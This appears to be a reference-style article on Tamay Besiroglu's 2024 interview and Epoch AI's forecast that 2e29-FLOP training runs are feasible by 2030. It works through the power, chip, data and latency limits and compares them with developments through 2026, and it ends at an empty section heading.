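# Tamay Besiroglu's 2024 forecasts of AI scaling and automation to 2030

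## The interview and the ideas behind it

AI scaling is the practice of making AI models more capable by using more computation to train them. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year for more than a decade. How long developers can keep up that pace depends on money, power supplies, chip factories and data.

Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher in economics and computing, discussed his forecasts with host Gus Docker in *Tamay Besiroglu on AI in 2030*, a podcast episode released on 11 October 2024. The podcast is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The conversation drew on *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a report that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, had published on 20 August. Besiroglu is the second of the report's seven listed authors, after Jaime Sevilla. The report's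 main finding was that by 2030 a developer could probably carry out a training run about 10,000 times the size of the one behind GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023.

Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022, and the podcast Hear This Idea introduced him as its associate director in *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. He has since acquired a commercial stake in the subject. In April 2025 he launched Mechanize, a startup that aims to "enable the full automation of the economy", and said he would leave Epoch to lead it, as Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025). Two Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, joined him; Erdil had also co-written the report. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI systems. On its website, it put its potential market at the world's total wages, around $60 trillion a year. Epoch had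 used the same figure in its report eight months earlier to argue that investors might reasonably put trillions of dollars into AI.

One critic on X took the move as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had fed directly into work on more capable models. It is much less clear that the stake biased the 2024 numbers. Epoch published its model's code and the sources of its inputs, so anyone can rerun the calculation. Besiroglu also did not go on to promise quick results. The 2025 interview he and Erdil gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel opens with a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI) headed "AGI will take another 3 decades".

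### The ten chapters

The episode starts with eight minutes on the importance of scaling. The next chapters cover how capable AI systems will be in 2030 (8:03) and reasoning, planning and agents (18:33). Agents are systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own. The interview then covers the automation of coding and mathematics (23:39), uncertainty about investing in AI (31:26), the gap between investment and returns (40:34), and compute, software and data (45:30). The chapter on inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, starts at 51:54 and lasts almost 17 minutes, longer than any before it. The last two chapters cover the returns to software research and development (1:08:49) and the limits to expanding compute (1:19:22).

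Epoch's report is mostly about the last of these. Much of the episode is about agents, automation and returns on investment, which the report covers only briefly or not at all.

The Future of Life Institute's page for the episode has a recording, chapter times and a link to the report, but no transcript. The forecast figures here therefore come from the report, and the account of Besiroglu's reasoning comes from other interviews that have transcripts.

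### Why compute is the thing to measure

Besiroglu set out his case for scaling three months later, in January 2025, in a conversation with Sevilla and Erdil on the first episode of Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*. He said that from about 1950 until the rise of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), the computation behind AI systems doubled every 18 to 24 months, roughly the pace of Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips. Since then it has grown four- to fivefold a year. When Epoch studied the causes of progress in language and vision models, it attributed more than half of the variation in performance to the compute used in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of general data. Better data and better algorithms accounted for the rest. When Sevilla pressed him for a split, Besiroglu put pre-training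 compute at "close to 50%".

Epoch AI is more guarded in a note to the report. Compute probably explains most of the gains from pre-training, but developers also improve models afterwards, for instance by training them further on worked problems, and the benefit of this later work varies a great deal. Epoch AI wrote that the relative importance of compute "becomes less clear" when both phases are counted. A forecast of training compute therefore covers something like half of what drives progress, and that half is easier to measure than the rest.

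Erdil had a historical argument for counting it anyway. In the 1970s and 1980s most researchers thought of AI as a search for better algorithms, which gave them no good way to predict when a machine would recognise objects in a scene. The roboticist Hans Moravec instead estimated how much computation the human visual cortex performs, extrapolated Moore's Law, and concluded that consumer hardware would match it between 2010 and 2020. Image recognition by neural networks did improve rapidly in that decade. One success picked out in hindsight proves little, but Epoch forecasts in much the same way, by finding quantities that have grown steadily and extrapolating them.

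### The size of a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP in a training run is its training compute. (FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip.) The totals are so large that researchers write them in shorthand. For example, Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, which is 2 followed by 25 zeros.

Two numbers determine the total. A model consists of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the pieces into which software cuts text or other data, on average a little less than a word each. To a good approximation:

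training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. Running a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6e25 FLOP for that model, close to the 4e25 in Epoch's report.

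A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more data. The Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, is to increase both together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Under the formula, training compute then equals 120 times the square of the number of parameters. By this rule, a training run of GPT-4's size would use roughly 400 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens, and a run with 10,000 times as much compute would need 100 times as many of each. Developers do not follow the rule exactly. Llama 3.1 405B used about 37 tokens per parameter. One reason to use more data than the rule recommends is that a smaller model is cheaper to run after training.

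Epoch counts chips of every make in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would match their total speed at 16-bit precision (each number stored in 16 binary digits). The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and it can perform about 1e15 FLOP/s at that precision. Meta used 16,000 of them for 72 days to train Llama 3.1 405B, which at full speed would have come to 1e26 FLOP. The actual total was 4e25 FLOP, about 40 per cent of that peak, and Epoch assumes the same rate when it calculates how many chips a future run would need.

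### Longer answers and better algorithms

Developers can use more compute when a model answers as well as when they train it. A trained model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to produce one token, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 400 billion parameters takes 8e14 FLOP, less than a second of a single H100's peak capacity. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the compute needed rises a hundredfold. On *Epoch After Hours*, Besiroglu said Epoch had earlier judged that such an increase was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. He thought OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had confirmed this.

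The rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute varies. In the August report, Epoch AI cites a better rate for chain-of-thought, the technique of having a model write out its intermediate steps. With this technique, ten times the inference compute gives a gain worth ten times the training compute. The benefit usually levels off after inference compute has grown 10 to 100 times, although it can continue for longer in tasks such as coding, where a program can test many attempts. A developer pays for a training run once, while longer reasoning adds a cost to every question. Still, a model can improve in this way without a larger training run, and a forecast of training runs misses that improvement.

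Better algorithms are the other source of progress outside the forecast. Their effect is measured by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same performance. Erdil estimated that the compute needed falls by a little more than half each year. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites an Epoch estimate that it falls to about a third. Combined with a fourfold yearly rise in compute, that would have the same effect as using twelve times as much compute each year with unchanged methods. The Chinchilla rule was an advance of this kind, since developers had been building models too large for their training data. Besiroglu thinks most of the gains come from a long tail of small improvements, which is why the yearly total looks smooth even though any single discovery is hard to foresee.

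Whether the pace could increase depends on how much progress extra research effort produces, which the episode's ninth chapter discusses. As Besiroglu had explained to Hear This Idea, he and his colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose community tests every proposed change by playing games against the existing version. They compared the number of tests, as a measure of effort, with the computing time that the accepted changes saved. Doubling the growth in effort slightly less than doubled the rate of improvement. This matters because AI systems might one day do this research themselves. If the returns were more than proportional, automated research could keep accelerating through software improvements alone. At the returns he found for chess, it would also need a growing supply of something else, such as chips. A chess program is only a rough proxy for a language model,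 and Besiroglu stressed how uncertain the comparable estimates for the whole economy are.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the same again

Epoch AI thinks it will be feasible by 2030 to train a model on 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. It compared this increase to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on around 2e21 FLOP, and GPT-4 on around 2e25.

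GPT-2 could continue a news story from its opening for a few paragraphs in fluent English, but it soon drifted off topic or contradicted itself, and it was of little use for tasks with a right answer. GPT-4 could solve many school math word problems, explain a contract clause, or write a short program from a description and correct it when it failed.

The comparison is a good guide to amounts of compute, within limits. Forethought estimates GPT-2's training compute at 4e21 FLOP, which would halve the ratio to 5,000. The first jump took about four years and the second would take about seven, giving algorithms more time to improve.

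Using compute to predict ability assumes that multiplying compute by the same factor again brings a gain of similar importance. *The Scaling Paradox* notes that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times more compute, and that in most fields a method needing 70 times the resources for a perceptible improvement would look like a failing one. Epoch saw a reliable return on investment in the same history. Both descriptions fit the numbers, and the disagreement is about how much each further step will be worth, which FLOP cannot measure.

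### Feasible, paid for, capable

People often conflate three claims about AI in 2030: that a training run of a given size will be feasible, that some company will pay for it, and that the resulting model will have a given ability. In its report, Epoch argues firmly only for the first. It calls runs of 2e29 FLOP "likely" to be feasible, at one point "very likely", and gives 80 per cent confidence ranges for how large a run power, chips, data and communication delays would each allow.

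They were far more tentative about investment. Such a run would cost a developer hundreds of billions of dollars, and they said that whether anyone would spend that much was outside the scope of their analysis, though they found it "at least plausible". The feasibility forecast could still be right even if no one funded the run. They did describe what might persuade investors, such as a model like GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion in its first year.

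The claim about what models will be able to do is weaker still. "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" says that if developers pursue the scale-up, "we might see" advances as drastic as those between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It names no task that a 2030 model would be able to do and gives no probability.

These distinctions are easy to blur in conversation. On *Epoch After Hours*, Sevilla said Epoch was "by default expecting" another 10,000-fold jump by the end of the decade, which is a prediction that it will happen. When Besiroglu asked how sure he was, Sevilla returned to the narrower claim that it could be done. He was "pretty confident" of that, "if there is the willingness to do it".

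Epoch AI later addressed the wider claims in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch argued that scaling was likely to continue through 2030 and would "deliver transformative capabilities across science and beyond". The full text, *AI in 2030*, lists a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons the trend might break, alongside shortages of chips or energy.

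## How the 2030 compute forecast was calculated

The figure of 2e29 FLOP began as an extrapolation. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs up to August 2024 had used about 5e25 FLOP, and extended the trend of fourfold yearly growth for another six years:

5e25 × 4^6 = 5e25 × 4,096 ≈ 2e29

The starting point makes little difference to the forecast. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8e25 FLOP, with growth of 4.1 times a year again gives about 2e29 FLOP. The growth rate matters much more, since at three times a year the 2030 figure would be under 4e28 FLOP.

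Most of the report is about whether the world could supply a training run of that size. It covers electric power, chips, training data and latency, meaning the unavoidable delays as a calculation passes through a model and between its chips. For each, Epoch AI estimated what would be available in 2030 and converted that into the largest training run it would allow. The ranges are 80 per cent confidence intervals, which leave a one in ten chance that the true value is below the range and the same chance that it is above.

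| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across distributed sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Training time of up to about nine months | 3e30 to 1e32 |

### Power

The power estimate starts from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip, or about 27 megawatts (MW) for all 16,000.

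A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI did not expect it to need 5,000 times the power. The computation that AI chips perform per watt had been rising by 28 per cent a year, enough for a fourfold gain by 2030. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster, would double efficiency again. Training runs were also getting about 20 per cent longer each year, so a 2030 run might last three times as long as Meta's 72 days. A longer run does not save energy, but it spreads the energy over more time and so needs a smaller supply at any moment. Together:

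5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200 times the power

200 × 27 MW ≈ 6 gigawatts (GW)

US data centres together used about 20 GW on average at the time. The largest energy-intensive factories, such as aluminium smelters, use around 1 GW each.

Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power, which falls short of the 6 GW target. It based this range on plans such as Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, and Stargate, a campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing and that might need 5 GW by 2030. At 5 GW, a 300-day training run would reach 2e29 FLOP, while a 100-day run would reach only about 7e28.

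A developer could get more power by splitting a training run among data centres in different regions. To calculate how much, Epoch AI estimated that all US data centres had a capacity of 40 GW and assumed this would grow by 15 per cent a year, reaching about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary uses such as web services and cloud storage would take up 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and devote 80 per cent of its share to one run, which would give the run about 8 GW.

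The range around this figure is wide because AI capacity is calculated by subtracting one large number from another. If total capacity grew by 10 per cent a year, the same method would leave about 11 GW for AI and 3 GW for the largest run. At 30 per cent, the figures would be more than 130 GW and about 35 GW. Epoch AI treated both growth rates as achievable.

Splitting a run across the country is technically possible because the sites only need to exchange results after each batch of data. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking the main US data centre regions, each exchange would take about 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could fit about 240 million exchanges, enough for about 6e31 FLOP. Cable capacity is a tighter limit, at 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, but adding fibre costs little compared with the chips.

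It is harder to say how far developers could expand the power supply beyond these forecasts. They could afford to build the plants, since powering the chips might cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips themselves by 2030. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. But transmission lines typically take about ten years, and new power plants had recently been waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. Epoch AI therefore assumed that supply would not exceed what utilities and independent analysts were already predicting.

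### Chips

At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform 2e15 FLOP/s. Running for six months at 40 per cent of that speed, 16 million H100s would complete 2e29 FLOP. A single developer would therefore need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If it could obtain only a fifth of world output, manufacturers would have to produce close to 100 million. Nvidia expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

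The shortage was in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, not in silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, gets about 28 H100s from each wafer, so 2 million H100s would take up only about 5 per cent of its capacity for that generation of chips. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory that deliver data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy, and suppliers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Packaging plants need complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff. TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024 and then expand it by 60 per cent a year through 2026.

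From these plans, Epoch AI projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, which would multiply output by between about 5 and 64 over six years. The simulation assumed that new chips would become 44 per cent faster each year, and added each year's production to the existing stock. After subtracting chips that belong to other companies or are answering users' questions, the median case leaves 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run of 9e29 FLOP, more than four times the target. These figures imply a training time of only a little over four months, so the forecast does not depend on very long runs.

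Besiroglu was more worried about chips than this median would suggest. On Epoch AI's podcast in January 2025, he estimated that AI labs had about 4 million H100-equivalents between them, and that TSMC would need to scale up production by roughly a factor of ten. He thought the company had been dragging its feet because it doubted that demand would last. If the large cloud companies did not convince it soon, by committing money to advance orders, "we might not produce enough GPUs". (GPUs are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

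### Data

At the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter, the formula for training compute becomes:

training compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, more than 30 times the largest known training datasets. That is enough to train a 25-trillion-parameter model using 7.5e28 FLOP, which Epoch rounds to 8e28. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, so the indexed web falls short by more than a third.

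Besiroglu said on the podcast that developers can train a model on the same text up to about ten times before the returns diminish seriously. But much of the web is not worth training on. In its central estimate, Epoch AI assumed five passes through the data and a fivefold reduction for poor quality, so the two adjustments cancel out.

The other source is images and video. The internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which add roughly 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. Epoch AI wrote that this would allow runs ten times larger than text alone would, but a tenfold increase requires about three times as much data, and images and video do not quite double it. By the formula, text, images and video together allow a run of about 2.5e29 FLOP, which is still enough for the target but with much less to spare.

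The top of the data range rests on more generous assumptions: 2 quadrillion tokens of text, plus 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion tokens. If that total doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80 per cent, and the model trains on the rest ten times, the result is over 20 quadrillion tokens. Because compute depends on the square of the number of tokens, a fiftyfold range in data becomes a more than thousandfold range in FLOP.

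Epoch AI left two opposing effects out of the calculation. Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, and such models could use up the available data with a tenth of the compute or less. However, a developer that runs out of data can still train a larger model on the same data, with a smaller gain from each additional FLOP.

It also left out synthetic data, text that AI models generate for training other models, even though the approach is promising. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model can write many solutions to a programming problem and keep those that pass the tests. The compute required might also be manageable. Suppose a model with N parameters generates data for a successor trained with ten times the compute. The successor has √10 times as many parameters and needs 6 × √10 × N FLOP to train on each token.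 If the older model uses ten times the usual compute to generate that token, it needs 10 × 2N FLOP. The two amounts are almost equal, so using synthetic data would roughly double the total compute.

However, no one had shown that the method worked for pre-training at the largest scale. Training repeatedly on model output might also make models worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. Erdil said on the podcast that a developer may have to discard most of the model's output. In DeepMind's work on the board game Go, generating the games took about 100 times as much compute as training on them. Epoch AI judged the evidence too mixed to include in the estimate.

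### Latency

Adding chips makes a training run faster only up to a point, because some of the work has to happen in order. The model processes one batch of data, adjusts its parameters, and then uses the adjusted model on the next batch. Within each batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. The minimum training time is therefore:

training time = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

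Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra data in a batch makes each step only slightly more accurate. Larger models also have more layers and need more data, so the minimum training time keeps rising.

Epoch AI based its estimate of the delay on existing hardware. One matrix multiplication, the basic operation in these models, takes at least 13.7 microseconds inside a server with eight chips, including communication between them. Each layer needs four multiplications in each direction, which take about 110 microseconds. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters, which would require 6e31 FLOP. Communication between servers is slower, so for a cluster of 300 million H100s, the delay per layer rises to about 400 microseconds and the limit falls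 to 7e30 FLOP. The final range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP also allows for batches that grow with the size of the model, an assumption that Epoch AI called speculative.

Even the bottom of this range is 15 times the 2030 target. The range will be hard to raise, though, because chipmakers have improved latency far more slowly than processing speed. Besiroglu said that the delay in reading ordinary computer memory had improved by only about 30 per cent in two decades.

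Hardware failures mattered even less. Erdil estimated from Meta's records that there was one failure for every 50,000 hours of chip time. A cluster of 50,000 chips would then have one failure an hour, and a cluster of millions would have them constantly. Meta's software saved the state of the training run at intervals and restarted it automatically after a failure. Erdil calculated that this approach would work for clusters of up to about 70 million chips.

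### Combining the limits

A training run needs all four things at once, so the scarcest one determines its maximum size. Epoch AI's simulation gave each uncertain input a range of values, based on estimates of its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For power, it took the lower of what distributed power and cable capacity would allow, or the single-campus figure if that was higher.

Some of the inputs were linked. In simulated futures where power supply grew quickly, chip production tended to grow quickly too, since the same investment would drive both. When chips improved slowly, training runs tended to last longer. Treating power supply and chip production as independent would have raised the chance that at least one of them fell short.

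Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. The target of 2e29 is ten times the bottom of the range for distributed power and a tenth of the top. That is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, so the power estimate alone gives the target roughly even odds. Calling such a run "very likely" to be possible also assumes that suppliers would build more if developers asked them three to five years in advance. Sevilla made the same argument on the podcast, calling power "the most malleable bottleneck". Chip production is harder to expand because so few companies can do it.

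Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked the constraints differently on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. He argued that US power would not be a problem and expected the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on advanced chips. That would make wafer production the bottleneck, but it had almost no effect on the results of the 2024 simulation.

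Epoch AI described the inputs as a mixture of evidence and "our own guesses and intuitions". The batch size of 60 million tokens came from speculation about GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that an image is worth between 2 and 290 tokens, and called this an extremely rough guess. It also used judgement to decide how strongly the inputs were linked. The simulation's results depend on these assumptions, and running it more times would not make the assumptions more accurate.

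### The weakest assumptions

The share of supply that one company could use directly affects both the power and the chip estimates. Epoch AI calculated it from Google's stock of chips at the beginning of 2024, which it put at about a third of the world total. It then assumed that 80 per cent of a company's compute would go to training. It reasoned that a company in 2030 would need as much compute to run its 2029 models as it had used to train them, and four times as much to train their successors. The resulting share was 26 per cent, with a range of 16 to 40.

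Later estimates are lower at each step. Epoch AI now puts Google's share of the world's AI compute at roughly 25 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google DeepMind probably used less than half of that share, because Google also rents out chips and runs other services. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to serving users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that a leading training run uses about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity.

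The 2.5 per cent figure is too low for a feasibility forecast because companies could do more than they choose to. A fairer test is a developer in OpenAI's position that puts all of its research compute, about 6 per cent of the total, into one run. With the 2024 supply forecasts otherwise unchanged, that comes to about 2 GW of power, enough for roughly 7e28 FLOP over seven months. The median chip supply would still allow about 2e29 FLOP, with nothing to spare. The 26 per cent figure looks too high for the mid-2020s, although it may not be for 2030. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic kept expanding a third faster than the world's supply, they would double their combined share in two and a half years.

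Training length is also uncertain. A developer that trains for too long finishes with an outdated model, because a competitor can start later with better chips and algorithms. Besiroglu compared this to setting out across the galaxy in a slow rocket and being overtaken by a faster one launched later. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) put the maximum at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later lowered it to about nine months and found that training times, which had been growing by 40 per cent a year, would reach that limit around 2027.

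Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. By September 2025, Epoch AI was citing reports that the training of leading models had settled at around two months. If the 2030 run lasts only as long as Llama's 72 days, the threefold reduction in power from a longer run no longer applies, and the run needs about 17 GW instead of 6. That is still within the range for distributed sites, but more than three times what the largest single campus was expected to supply. A two-month run would also need about 48 million H100-equivalents instead of 16 million.

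The value of pictures and video is the least certain of the three, since it is unclear whether they teach a model to reason. Sevilla thought a model might learn some physics from videos of falling objects, but said he was "not super convinced". Epoch AI noted in 2025 that models still performed worse on images than on text, and was unsure whether developers would want to expand this kind of training much.

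The data limit has nonetheless become less worrying because of generated training data, which the forecast left out. Developers now train models to reason by having them attempt problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI cited an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems yielded trillions of tokens of generated training data for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is still uncertain how much this helps outside fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

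## Compute, power and spending since the interview

If the largest training run had grown fourfold a year from 5e25 FLOP in August 2024, it would have reached about 1.2e27 FLOP by December 2026, more than two years into the six-year forecast. The largest run on public record was less than half that size, although the supply of chips and power had matched or exceeded the forecast.

### Training runs

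In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It used about 5e26 FLOP, a level the forecast's trend line did not reach until about April 2026. But the record has barely risen since xAI's previous model, Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates used 4.6e26 FLOP.

Getting from 5e26 to 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase in four years, or about 4.4 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But most of the evidence for that rate is old, because Epoch AI has "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025".

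Companies now disclose so little that the true record may be higher. Where a developer gives no details, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, the method gives 6.4e25 FLOP. Elsewhere, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4.5 cost only a little less to train than Grok 4, which would imply several times that much compute. If a company has completed a run of 1.2e27 FLOP without disclosing it, the growth needed from here falls to about 3.5 times a year.

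Part of the slowdown was real, though. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, its main release of August 2025, on less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods of training models to reason. Developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for the post-training that follows it. From late 2024, the new methods made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match what had taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

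OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more training problems, and competitors were already ahead of it in coding. Although the final training run shrank, OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The saving was also temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level in eight months. Tripling it would then cost about as much as tripling all training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

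A shortage of chips held companies back as well. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. By his estimate, a 1e27 FLOP training run would have needed about half of them for three months. He expected no pre-training run of that size until 2027. The forecast's trend line crosses 1e27 FLOP in October 2026, so the delay would be modest if he is right.

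Enough hardware now exists for such a run. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could complete 1e27 FLOP in under three weeks and about 5e27 in 100 days, the latter being four times the trend. SpaceXAI shares the site with other companies, so these figures are not a prediction of what it will train. But the 2024 forecast was about what would be feasible, and the feasible scale is ahead of that forecast.

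### Inference-time compute

Since the interview, inference (running models to answer questions) has become at least as large a use of chips as training. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI found that large developers had been using 60 to 80 per cent of their compute for inference.

Developers still have reason to spend on training, because neglecting either training or inference wastes money. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a tenfold increase in inference compute. A company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could then get the same results with 10 units on each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. Epoch AI calculated that even a five-to-one exchange rate would leave about 20 per cent of the budget for training. The argument fails if one kind of compute can no longer replace the other, for example because longer reasoning stops helping.

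The capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In October Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using leading models. Demand has grown even faster. The price of an hour on a GPU rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, by Epoch AI's account. A developer planning a very large training run therefore has to set aside chips that paying customers want to use.

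### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The 2024 forecast assumed that the number of chips would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and that new chips would get 44 per cent faster each year. Together, these imply 1.9- to 2.9-fold growth a year, so the actual rate is in the upper half of the range. Sales do not show the production shortfall that Besiroglu feared in January 2025.

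Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, which implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU, the AI chip it makes with Google. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will reach about 860 million by the end of 2029. If they grow 1.9-fold, the bottom of the forecast range, it will reach about 360 million. A training run of 2e29 FLOP needs fewer than 20 million, or between 2 and 6 per cent of these totals. A single developer could plausibly set aside that many, so chip supply should not prevent such a run unless sales growth slows sharply.

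### Data centres and power

xAI's first Colossus data center opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. Using satellite images and permits, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since then. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

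The 2024 report estimated that one campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. One site has already reached the bottom of that range. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first. The site could supply about 1,037 MW to its computing equipment, compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2 and 824 MW at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. These figures exclude cooling, which adds 20 to 40 per cent. About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

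| Site | Planned power for computing | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Growing from 1,037 MW to 2,263 MW by spring 2028 means doubling about every 16 months, slower than the recent pace. If that rate continued, the largest site would still have about 5 GW at the start of 2030 and almost 7 GW by the middle of the year. The 2024 report's estimate for a training run of 2e29 FLOP was 6 GW. No company has begun building a site of that size, but gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so a company could still start one in time for 2030.

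Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, made a new forecast of how much power the largest training run will draw in 2030. They started with training compute growing four to five times a year. Chips become about 40 per cent more efficient each year, and the forecast assumed that runs would lengthen by 10 to 20 per cent a year, much less than before. After accounting for both, power grows by up to 2.9 times a year, compared with 2.2 times historically. The forecast rises from just over 100 MW at the start to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030.

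This is a forecast of demand, made without checking whether utilities could supply the upper end. The 2028 plans are much closer to the lower end. Developers can also train a model across several campuses, as Google DeepMind already has. Epoch AI and EPRI thought that AI data centres in the United States could plausibly have more than 50 GW in total by 2030, compared with about 30 GW in the 2024 report.

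### Data

Growth in training data is harder to measure because developers often don't disclose the size of their datasets. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI found that the datasets used to train language models had been growing 2.7-fold a year. Starting from Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, datasets growing at that rate would reach 500 trillion tokens, the size of the indexed web, around the start of 2028. Epoch AI thought developers might run out of public text before 2027, particularly if they kept training smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

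Reasoning training generates most of its own text, so the scarce inputs are now problems and a reliable way to score the answers. Epoch AI listed the supply of these practice tasks and of high-quality pre-training text among the factors that could hold back larger runs. The 2024 forecast measured data only in tokens, so the data limit is the hardest of the four to check.

### Revenue and losses

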